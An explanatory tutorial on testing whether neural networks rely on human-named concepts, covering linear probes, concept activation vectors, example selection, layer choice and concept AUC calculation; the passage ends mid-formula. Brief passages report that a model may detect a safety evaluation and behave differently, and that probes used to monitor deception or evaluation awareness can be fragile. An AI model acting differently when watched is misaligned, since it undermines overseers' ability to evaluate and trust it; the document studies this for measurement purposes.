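# Testing whether a neural network relies on a human-named concept, and measuring concept AUC

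## What it means to test a network for a concept

A concept test examines a trained neural network for a property that people have a name for, such as "striped", "negative sentiment" or "a ruler in the photograph". The tester looks for the property in the numbers the network computes between input and answer, then tries to find out whether the answer depends on it. The first finding doesn't establish the second, because a network can compute a value that tracks the ruler without using that value to produce its answer. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from how easily people confuse the two findings.

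The standard worry comes from medicine, where a network can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. Photographs of skin lesions often show other things too. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) lists surgical skin markings, band-aids, rulers and camera reflections in ISIC 2019, a benchmark collection of skin-cancer images. If dermatologists mostly lay a ruler beside lesions that already look suspicious, then "ruler" predicts "cancer", and a classifier that relies on the ruler will do well until it is used in a clinic with other habits. Models of brain disease can rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site in the same way. An auditor can run a concept test on a trained network without its training data, using only access to the network's internal numbers and a set of labelled examples, called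 the auditing dataset.

A good answer from a language model does not establish how the model arrived at it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models with identical outputs may run very different computations, one of them brittle, and that a model may detect signs of a safety evaluation and behave differently during it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe a similar problem in fairness, using the example of a network that screens résumés. An outsider can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but only the network's own computation determines whether the score depends on it.

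### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear step, and passes a new list to the next layer. In a hypothetical skin-cancer classifier, the first list is the pixels of a photograph and the last is a single cancer score. The concept we want to test for is "ruler in the photograph".

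A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They can be treated as a vector, z, so a layer with 512 activations gives every photograph a position in a 512-dimensional space. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits the network at the chosen layer into a function h, which turns the input x into activations, z = h(x), and a function g, which turns the activations into the output, g(z). Concept tests work on z. They can check whether z reveals the ruler, which depends on h, and whether the ruler makes a difference to the score, which depends on how g uses z.

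In the same framework, a concept is a function that assigns each input a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Nobody can write that function down for "ruler", so in practice people define it with labelled examples, such as photographs with and without a ruler. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) stress in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that the examples need not come from the training data and that the concept need not be one of the labels the network learned. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units that no human phrase describes. A test based on labelled examples can cover only the concepts that people can label.

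A probe is a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations while the network itself stays frozen. The usual kind is linear, a weighted sum with a threshold:

score(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

The probe classifies a photograph as containing a ruler when its score is above zero. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two sets of examples. The vector w points in the direction in which activations become more ruler-like. Kim and colleagues named this direction the concept activation vector, or CAV. Concept AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random photograph with a ruler a higher score than a random one without.

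### From thermometers to bottlenecks

By about 2015, language researchers were fitting classifiers of this kind to see whether a layer's activations could be used to predict properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did much to establish the name "probe" and the general case for linear ones. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a model, measuring it without influencing it. They trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict each picture's class. The error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed.

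That result reflects a change in form, because no layer can add information about the picture. Whatever the deepest layer holds was already in the pixels, but later layers arrange it so that a weighted sum can tell the classes apart. Similarly, the ruler is in the photograph from the start, and a linear probe measures whether the network has put information about the ruler into an easily readable form. This is a stronger condition than the information merely being present.

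Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the labels their networks had learned to predict, but noted that any other factor could be probed for too. Kim and colleagues tested for other concepts, such as "striped", and also measured how those concepts affect a network's output. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how often a small step along the "striped" direction would raise a network's score for "zebra". They tried it on networks that classify everyday photographs and on one that grades diabetic eye disease.

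Another approach is to build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concept predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a version that estimates features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing from a knee X-ray, then computes the severity of arthritis from those estimates. A radiologist can correct an estimate and see how the severity grade changes. The design guarantees that the output depends on the concept scores, but extra information about the label can leak through those scores, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the final stage can come to rely on it.

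### Recoverable, sensitive, reliant

An ordinary network offers neither guarantee, and three properties need to be tested separately. The concept is recoverable if a probe can predict it from the network's activations on examples the probe has not seen. The output is sensitive to the concept's direction if it changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. The network relies on the concept if changing only the concept would change the output. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a bird classifier that does not rely on the background gives the same label when only the background changes.

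A small example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the chosen layer of the skin classifier has two activations. One, a, measures how irregular the lesion's border is. The other varies across four versions of the network. Each version reports cancer when its score is above zero.

| Version | The other activation, r | Cancer score | Can a linear probe find the ruler? | Score at a = 0.5, without and with a ruler |
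|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with a ruler, 0 without | 3a + 2r − 2 | yes | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| B | 1 with a ruler, 0 without | 3a − 2 | yes | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| C | +1 for a white ruler, −1 for a black one, 0 for none | 3a + 2r² − 2 | no | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| D | skin tone | 3a − 2 | no | −0.5 and −0.5 |

A probe on r works perfectly in both A and B, with the same weights and AUC. But the ruler changes the verdict from benign to cancer in A and has no effect on it in B. Refining the probe's score can't distinguish A from B, because they differ only in what happens after the layer.

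Measuring sensitivity helps, but sensitivity is not the same as reliance either. Suppose rulers in the auditing dataset tend to appear with irregular borders. A probe fitted to those photographs may then put some weight on *a* as well, giving the direction (0.6, 0.8). Version B's score rises along that direction at a rate of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, although B does not use rulers. Sensitivity can also miss reliance. If the ruler's contribution in version A were a sudden jump at *r* = 0.5 rather than a steady slope, a small step from *r* = 0 or *r* = 1 would not change the score, but the ruler would still determine the classification. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) accordingly gives each concept two directions, one for reading it off the activations and another for measuring how the prediction changes with the amount of the concept present.

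A network can rely on a concept in the input or on one internal representation of it, and these require different tests. For the first, a tester edits the ruler out of the photograph and checks whether the score drops. For the second, the tester leaves the photograph alone and removes one direction from the activations. If the network records the ruler in two places and either copy is enough to keep the score up, removing one copy does not lower the score, even though editing out the ruler would. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that an unchanged output after such a removal does not prove that the network doesn't use the information. An internal edit can also change the output without controlling the intended feature. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes earlier work in which this happened because manipulating part of the activations set off a parallel pathway.

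Neither meaning concerns the causes of disease. Koh and colleagues imagine swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model may rely heavily on swelling, and correcting its estimate of the swelling may make its arthritis grade more accurate, even if inducing swelling in a patient would not change the arthritis.

### Four cases

The table shows four versions, which differ in whether a linear probe can recover the concept and whether the network relies on it. There are examples of each in real networks, though they are not always clear-cut.

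A network trained on Othello, a board game with black and white discs, provides an example of a concept that is both recoverable and used. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language-model-style network only on lists of moves, to predict a legal next move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player about to move, and reached 99.6% accuracy. To test use, they added the probe's own directions to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. This is about as good as such evidence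 gets, because the direction that reads the concept also controls the network's behaviour.

A probe can recover a concept that training gave the network no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help tell the answers apart. A small nonlinear probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors, and when a network of this design started from random vectors instead, the probe reached only 61%. Training never rewarded the use of tense, but an intervention is needed to test whether changing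 a verb's tense would change the output.

Whether a concept can be recovered also depends on the layer being tested. Rane and colleagues took a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a microscope-lens artefact and gave it photographs containing one. The artefact showed up in the early layers because it was in the picture, and the later layers filtered it out. Even within a single layer of a language model, the features that reveal a concept can differ from those that drive the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that produce a probe's score in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that these features barely overlapped with the ones driving the generated text. This complicates the use of probes to monitor toxicity or deception.

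A linear probe may miss a concept that a network uses only because the tester has described it in the wrong terms. The Othello network was for a while the best-known example. Li and colleagues probed it for "black", "white" and "empty". Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. Editing the activations to match a changed board changed the predicted moves, so the network was clearly using the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because of the choice of concept. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the direction for "black" reverses every turn.

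Renaming a concept does not always reveal a linear representation. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat a short random sequence of symbols. The smallest networks stored the symbol at each position by magnitude instead of direction. Replacing a symbol by swapping out a linear part of the activations gave the correct output about 0% of the time, while edits that respected the magnitudes worked 83% to 87% of the time. The failed edits were linear interventions, not probes, but the results show that a network can depend on information that no separate set of directions contains. Larger networks on the same task did use directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review many results on both sides and conclude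 that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

The remaining concepts are neither recoverable nor used. For the skin classifier, the day of the week on which someone took the photograph is probably one, since it leaves no trace in the pixels. Such cases are hard to prove, because a better probe might succeed where others failed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports examples of this from 72 combinations of language model and task. In ten of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the model's behaviour, but linear readouts of the activations could not find the corresponding answer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of those ten. In the other five, every decoder failed even though steering worked.

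## Collecting concept examples and training the probe

A probe can fail because the network holds no trace of the concept, but also because the tester chose poor examples or the wrong layer. Most of the choices that matter come before anyone fits a classifier. For the ruler in the skin-cancer network, a test usually runs like this:

1. Collect photographs with a ruler (positives) and without one (negatives).
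2. Divide them into training, validation and test sets, keeping all photographs of one patient in the same set.
3. Run every photograph through the frozen network and store the activations z at the chosen layer.
4. Standardise the activations. Compute the mean m_j and standard deviation s_j of each activation on the training set, then replace z_j with (z_j − m_j)/s_j in all three sets.
5. Fit the probe on the training set, and use the validation set to choose settings such as the layer and the penalty on large weights.
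6. Score the test set once, after making every other choice.

The test set is essential because a linear probe can fit its training data perfectly without detecting the concept. Suppose the layer has 512 activations and the training set has 70 positive and 70 negative photographs. A flat boundary can almost always separate 140 points in a 512-dimensional space, however they are labeled, so the probe would reach 100% accuracy on the training photographs even if their labels were random.

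Keeping each patient's photographs in the same set stops the probe from scoring well by recognising lesions it saw in training. If a clinic photographed each lesion three times and the tester put a random 70% of the photographs in the training set, about 91% of the test photographs (1 − 0.3²) would have a near-copy there. Passages from the same source cause the same problem in text. The effect depends on how many related items there are. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a set of 400 prompts with five repeats, and keeping the repeats together lowered a word-counting classifier's AUC only from 0.994 to 0.993.

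The effect was far larger in Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater's *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026). They estimated which directions in HuBERT, a speech network, carry the speaker's identity, deleted those directions, and trained a new probe to identify the speaker from what was left. When they used the same 40 speakers to estimate the directions and to train the new probe, the probe did no better than chance (2.7%). When they used 40 different speakers for the new probe, it was still right 54.4% of the time. The deleted directions had mostly captured what distinguished the original 40 speakers from each other.

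### What the negatives teach the probe

A probe picks up whatever separates the positives from the negatives, so the negatives define the concept as much as the positives do. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, showed how much this matters for melanoma. They trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 to recognise melanoma, with an AUC of 0.91. Their concept examples came from derm7pt, skin images that experts had labelled for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. The researchers themselves labelled three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

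The researchers used 70 images per concept. With random images as negatives, probes for the medical concepts were right 50–65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that the experts had marked "absent" for the concept raised this to 60–75%. Probes for confounders, such as rulers, reached 80–90%, which the researchers attributed to the simplicity of those concepts. So, at least with this many examples, linear probes could detect a ruler from the network's activations more accurately than they could detect the features a dermatologist looks for.

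Random negatives may cause trouble partly because some of them contain the concept. If 30% of the "negatives" show streaks, even a perfect streak detector scores only 85% on a balanced set. Negatives marked "absent" avoid this, but they caused a different problem. The direction for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the direction for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine similarity of 0.11 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Its similarity to every other concept's direction was zero or negative. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

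Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negatives, and a little algebra shows how that could happen. Let p be the average change in activations when blood vessels are visible at all, and let q be the part that depends on their regularity:

- absent: m
- regular: m + p + q
- irregular: m + p − q

Subtracting the "absent" average gives p + q for "regular" vessels and p − q for "irregular" ones, where p is the effect of the vessels' presence on the activations and q is the effect of their regularity. The dot product of these two differences is ‖p‖² − ‖q‖², which is positive when presence changes the activations more than regularity does. Both probes then mostly detect vessels. Using irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones cancels p and leaves 2q. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical probes was suitable for measuring the network's sensitivity, even though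 the "absent" negatives had raised accuracy.

The positive examples can also narrow the concept unintentionally. In synthetic images, positive examples with stripes only on the left produced a direction for stripes on the left. In the melanoma experiment, the "dark borders" direction depended mostly on the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example images improved the accuracy of all the confounder probes, though the "dark borders" direction remained uneven. Correlations between concepts are harder to remove, and Rane and colleagues found that these correlations can make a probe flag artefacts the network never learned to use.

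Good examples take work to collect, and Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *LG-CAV* that the quality of CAVs drops when there are few examples. They instead start from a written description of the concept. A vision-language model, trained to match pictures with text, rates how well each picture in a common pool fits the description. The researchers then train a vector in the target network so that its cosine similarity with each picture's activations reproduces those ratings, after adjusting for the two models' different scales. This saves labelling, but any mistake the vision-language model makes about the description carries over to the CAV.

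### Four ways to turn examples into a probe

Logistic regression is a standard linear probe. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

P(ruler | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

and picks w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights. Many CAV studies use a linear support vector machine instead, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

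A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

There are no settings to tune. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a more general version based on covariance. With t as the concept label,

v = cov(z, t) / var(t).

This "signal" vector gives the average change in each activation per unit of the concept. The formula predicts the activations from the label, the reverse of logistic regression. For labels of 0 and 1, the vector equals the difference of means. The formula also works for graded labels, such as the visible length of a ruler.

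The weights of a good classifier can point well away from the signal vector. Suppose a ruler raises activation r by 1 and leaves activation u unchanged. The photograph's brightness, with variance 1, moves both activations equally, and each has some noise of its own with variance 0.1. For bell-shaped data with the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups, the best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Here that gives:

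- difference of means: (1, 0)
- best classifier weights: proportional to (1.1, −1)

The classifier subtracts u because this cancels the brightness. Its weights give an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the difference of means, but the two vectors are 42° apart. Moving the activations along the classifier's weights would lower u, which adding a ruler never does. A sensitivity test along those weights would therefore also measure the network's response to u.

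The units of the activations can also make the classifier's weights point in a different direction from the concept's effect. Suppose a ruler shifts two equally noisy, uncorrelated activations by the same amount, so that the classifier weights them equally. Multiplying the first activation by 10 changes the ruler's effect from (1, 1) to (10, 1), but unpenalised logistic regression compensates by changing its weights from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1). The predictions stay the same, but the weights are now about 79° from the ruler's effect. Standardising the activations fixes the units but not the brightness problem. Converting back to the original activations then requires dividing each fitted weight by the activation's standard deviation, s_j, but multiplying each step by s_j.

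Pahde and colleagues tested this on networks where they could work out the true direction. For example, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC 2019 and compared activations for the same picture with and without the timestamp. They also brightened hand X-rays and used synthetic birds. At every convolutional layer of the VGG16 networks they tested, the signal vector was closer to the true direction, but the support vector machine separated the examples better. They therefore recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept and signal vectors for representing its direction.

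That recommendation relies on their proof that noise averages out of the signal vector, which assumes the noise is independent of the concept label. If photographs with rulers also tend to show irregular borders, the difference of means includes the borders, however many photographs the tester collects. A classifier may partly correct for this by giving the border activation less weight. The signal vector is the safer choice when the tester has matched the positives and negatives on everything else, ideally by photographing or editing the same scene with and without the concept.

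All of these methods give one direction per concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why one direction may not be enough. A network trained only to tell animals apart might place tigers, lions, cows and zebras at the four corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, because its training doesn't reward grouping striped animals together. A straight line can then separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

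They instead compare how close an activation vector is to the positives and to the negatives:

ρ(z) = average of κ(z, zᵢ) over positives − average of κ(z, zᵢ) over negatives

Here κ measures closeness and shrinks with distance, such as exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²). The concept's region is roughly where ρ is positive, and in practice a support vector machine with a curved boundary finds it. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, this classifier outperformed linear probes on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, especially in the deeper layers.

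Crabbé and van der Schaar then score a class by the share of its examples that fall inside the concept's region. Across the three datasets, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 1.00 with the share of examples that people had labelled with the concept, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for TCAV scores. However, this comparison tests whether a score matches how often the concept appears in the data, not whether the network uses the concept. A curved boundary also makes it easier for the probe to learn the concept itself instead of detecting what the network has learned, which is one reason to compare it with a probe trained on control labels.

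### Several directions for one concept

Linear methods can all find a concept but locate it in different places. Naowarat and colleagues compared five of them on the language model BERT and on HuBERT. Each method picked out a subspace, the set of all combinations of one or more directions. They then trained new probes on the part of the activations inside the subspace and on the part left after removing it. If a subspace holds all the information about a concept, probes trained on the part inside it should have high accuracy, and probes trained on the rest should do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

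| Method | Gender in BERT: inside / after removal | Speech sounds in HuBERT: inside / after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% / 98.7% | 87.0% / 85.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3% / 99.0% | 82.5% / 86.0% |
| Principal components of class means | 99.2% / 58.2% | 76.6% / 29.6% |
| Covariance with the label | 99.1% / 58.6% | 76.6% / 29.6% |
| LEACE | 99.3% / 58.6% | 82.6% / 29.6% |
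| Guessing the commonest answer | 53.5% | 7.8% |

Logistic regression found a direction in BERT's activations that reveals the gender of a biography's subject almost perfectly. After that direction was removed, gender was still readable from the rest of the activations at 98.7%, so BERT also held it elsewhere. A tester who studies the geometry of one good probe's direction may therefore be studying only one of several copies.

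LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, does well on both counts because it combines two of the vectors described above. For a yes-or-no concept with d = μ₊ − μ₋, the part it removes from the activations (measured from their mean) is

d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹z) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

LEACE measures the amount of the concept using the classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹d, but subtracts along the difference of means, d. This fits the table, where LEACE matches discriminant analysis inside the subspace and the covariance method after removal.

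LEACE is also mathematically guaranteed to stop any linear probe from recovering the concept, but only on the data used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues used three separate sets: one to find the subspace, one to train the new probe and one to test it. On the test set, the new probe still identified speech sounds 29.6% of the time. This is a good reason to use three sets whenever a study makes claims about a subspace as well as a probe's accuracy.

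### Choosing the layer

Simple properties such as colour tend to be easiest to detect in early layers and more abstract ones in later layers, but there are many exceptions. In the melanoma network, probes for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, probably because those layers keep less detail about position. HuBERT's early layers are better for identifying the speaker, and its later layers are better for identifying speech sounds.

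A network also usually has no single "ruler direction" shared by all its layers. Suppose a step along one vector in an early layer produced the same step in a later layer for every input. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the computation between the layers would then have to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each such step. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet that condition. A CAV is therefore specific to its layer, and sensitivity scores from different layers can disagree.

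Some studies locate the layer before fitting anything else. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) describes a search through a language model for the point where the task becomes explicit in the activations. The researchers found it at layer 30 and then estimated a subspace there. Picking the layer with the best test score is less reliable. When Noël reanalysed a study of this kind, resampling the test items moved the best layer by 26% of the network's depth in the median case, and by as much as 83%.

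An alternative is to report every layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) did this for a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers took human chess concepts that a computer can calculate from any board position, then fitted linear probes for them at successive layers and successive saved versions of the network. Plotting the scores against depth and training time shows where and when each concept becomes readable, though not whether AlphaZero uses it. Nicolson and colleagues list the study among those that would have benefited from checking whether concepts overlap and whether their directions depend on position. Overlap is a concern in chess because the side with more pieces usually also has the better position.

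### Token position and wording in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation vector for each token at every layer. The tester has to decide which tokens' activations to use. The last token is a common choice because, in a model that reads from left to right, its activations can draw on the whole prompt. The other common choice is the mean over all tokens. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores of the individual tokens, so if a concept shows up at only one token out of 200, that token's score gets 1/200 of the weight.

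Whether it is better to probe the last token or a mean over tokens can depend on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for whether a prompt looks like a test, built from 16 pairs of prompts that the researchers kept separate from the evaluation data. At the last token, the probes worked best in the middle or late layers for five of the six models. For the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the researchers also reported results for a mean over tokens. If they had reported only last-token results, a reader might have concluded that most of Nemotron's layers carried no information about whether a prompt looks like a test.

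The wording of the examples can matter even more. Noël examined the usual way of building an "evaluation awareness" direction, which subtracts the average activations on prompts that read as ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, wrapped identical tasks in all 36 combinations and ran them through ten open-weight models. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For different pairs of framings, the similarity was 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. Using the last token instead of the mean gave similar results, 0.9835 and 0.3520. Testing the direction only on different tasks would therefore have missed how much it depended on the wording.

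The choice of framing can reverse a study's conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, Noël kept the framing that announced a test and changed only the one for ordinary use. The correlation between the awareness score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, and was positive in 21 of the 36 combinations and negative in the other 15. Four models are a small sample, but the correlation also took both signs in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both of their results fall within the range Noël got from a single design.

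Smaller decisions, which published descriptions often omit, also have a large combined effect on the scores. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the same published description but differed in details such as how they handled blank tokens, line breaks and long prompts. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, about ten times as much as the differences between the models.

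Adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because different framings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would be enough to meet the usual standard of reliability. The exact figures depend on the framings Noël happened to write. As with patients and speakers, the remedy is to collect examples in many wordings and keep some wordings entirely for the test set.

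## Calculating concept AUC

Each photograph in the test set now has a score from the probe and a label from a person. Concept AUC compares the two without a threshold. Counting how often they agree would require one, and zero is not always a good choice because the offset b learned in training depends on how common rulers were in the training set.

### The ROC curve and its area

Suppose the test set has nine photographs, and the probe reports these probabilities of a ruler:

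- with a ruler: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4
- without a ruler: 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

If scores at or above a threshold of 0.5 count as "ruler", the probe flags three of the four photographs with rulers and two of the five without, so it is right on 6 of the 9. Its true positive rate, the share of positives it flags, is 3/4, and its false positive rate, the share of negatives it flags, is 2/5. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from above the highest score to below the lowest.

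The curve starts at the bottom left, where the probe flags nothing. It rises by 1/4 each time the threshold passes a positive and moves right by 1/5 each time it passes a negative. The area underneath therefore consists of five columns, one for each negative, each 1/5 wide:

(2/4 + 3/4 + 4/4 + 4/4 + 4/4) / 5 = 0.85

The height of a column is the share of positives that outscore that negative. Two of the four positives beat the negative at 0.7, three beat the one at 0.5, and all four beat the rest. Adding up the columns amounts to counting the positive–negative pairs in the right order:

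AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

for m positives and n negatives. Here that is 17/20, or 0.85, which is also the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. Ties count half because the threshold passes both photographs at once. The curve then moves diagonally and cuts that pair's rectangle in two.

With thousands of photographs, sorting the scores is faster than comparing every pair. If R is the sum of the ranks of the m positives, with the lowest score ranked 1, the number of correctly ordered pairs is R − m(m + 1)/2. The positives in the example have ranks 4, 6, 8 and 9, so 27 − 10 = 17 pairs are correctly ordered.

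An AUC of 1 means every positive outscores every negative, so some threshold separates them perfectly. Random scores give 0.5 on average. An AUC below 0.5 means negatives tend to outscore positives, and reversing the scores would turn 0.15 into 0.85. On new examples from the same source, a result far below 0.5 usually points to swapped labels, a very small test set or a correlation that changed direction between training and testing.

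Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, report mean concept AUCs as low as 0.17 for models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human labels. Taken literally, 0.17 means that the model ordered about 83% of pairs backwards. Debole et al. suggest that poor labels are the cause, but labels that were merely noisy would pull the AUC towards 0.5. These figures are hard to interpret without an explanation for the reversal.

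The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the offset b or converting the weighted sum into a probability doesn't affect it. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that 90% of photographs scored 0.9 contain a ruler, or that any particular threshold works well.

AUC also tends to be higher than accuracy for the same probe, so the two are not directly comparable across studies. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, and the groups are the same size, the best achievable accuracies correspond to these AUCs:

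| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

On that assumption, Nicolson and colleagues' better set of medical probes, with accuracies of 60–75%, would have AUCs of about 0.64 to 0.83, and their probes for confounders such as rulers about 0.88 to 0.97.

### Rare concepts

If 2% of photographs contain a ruler, a probe that always outputs "absent" is 98% accurate. Its AUC is only 0.5, because it gives every photograph the same score and every pair is a tie. For this reason, PyC Team's tutorial on concept bottleneck models, *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, recommends AUC for concepts with very unequal numbers of positives and negatives.

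AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, because each of the two rates is calculated within one group, either the positives or the negatives. Suppose the tester replaces each negative in the example with ten copies. The test set then has 4 positives and 50 negatives, 170 of the 200 pairs are in order, and the AUC is still 0.85. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probe correctly flags 3 photographs and incorrectly flags 20. Its precision, the share of flagged photographs that contain a ruler, falls from 3/5 to 3/23, or 13%.

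For a concept with prevalence π,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with a classifier that finds 68% of positives and wrongly flags 4% of negatives. When half of the cases are positive, about 94 of every 100 alerts are correct. When 5% are positive, fewer than 48 are.

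A precision–recall curve shows this effect by plotting precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. A common summary of the curve is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive's score. For the original nine photographs, it is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/6)/4 = 0.85. With the copied negatives, it falls to 0.60.

The average precision of random guessing also changes with the concept's prevalence. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the precision–recall curve always ends at the prevalence, because a probe that flags everything is right exactly as often as the concept occurs. An average precision of 0.30 is worse than guessing when half of the photographs contain a ruler, but far better than guessing when 2% do.

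According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), each ROC curve on a fixed test set corresponds to one precision–recall curve, apart from the point where recall is zero. The areas under the two curves differ because they weight mistakes differently. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that correcting any misordered pair of neighbouring scores raises the ROC area by the same amount, whereas the precision–recall area rises more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking.

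The nine photographs contain two such mistakes, 0.7 above 0.6 and 0.5 above 0.4. Correcting either one raises the AUC from 0.85 to 0.90. Correcting the higher one raises average precision from 0.85 to 0.92, but correcting the lower one raises it only to 0.89.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between ROC area and precision–recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positives are. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that said the precision–recall area is always better when positives are rare, 167 of them without a citation. They also simulated two groups of people, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change in scores that most improved the precision–recall area favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic of two simulations it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing by ROC area improved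 the ranking in both groups. This difference matters to an auditor who combines photographs from clinics that use rulers at different rates.

The ROC area is usually the better main measure of whether a concept is recoverable, because it doesn't depend on prevalence, which the tester often sets by deciding how many examples of each kind to collect. The precision–recall area is better when someone will act on the highest-scoring examples and needs few false alarms. For example, a hospital might use the probe to find photographs with rulers in its archive and have staff check each one it flags. The test set then needs the same prevalence as the archive, and the report should state that prevalence.

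Average precision also depends on which class counts as positive, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022) advises choosing the rarer one. The ROC area stays the same if the tester swaps the classes and reverses the scores.

### Uncertainty

An AUC from nine photographs is weak evidence. There are 126 ways to order four positives and five negatives, and 7 of them rank at least 17 of the 20 pairs correctly. Random scores would therefore do at least as well as this probe 5.6% of the time.

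James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982. For an AUC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

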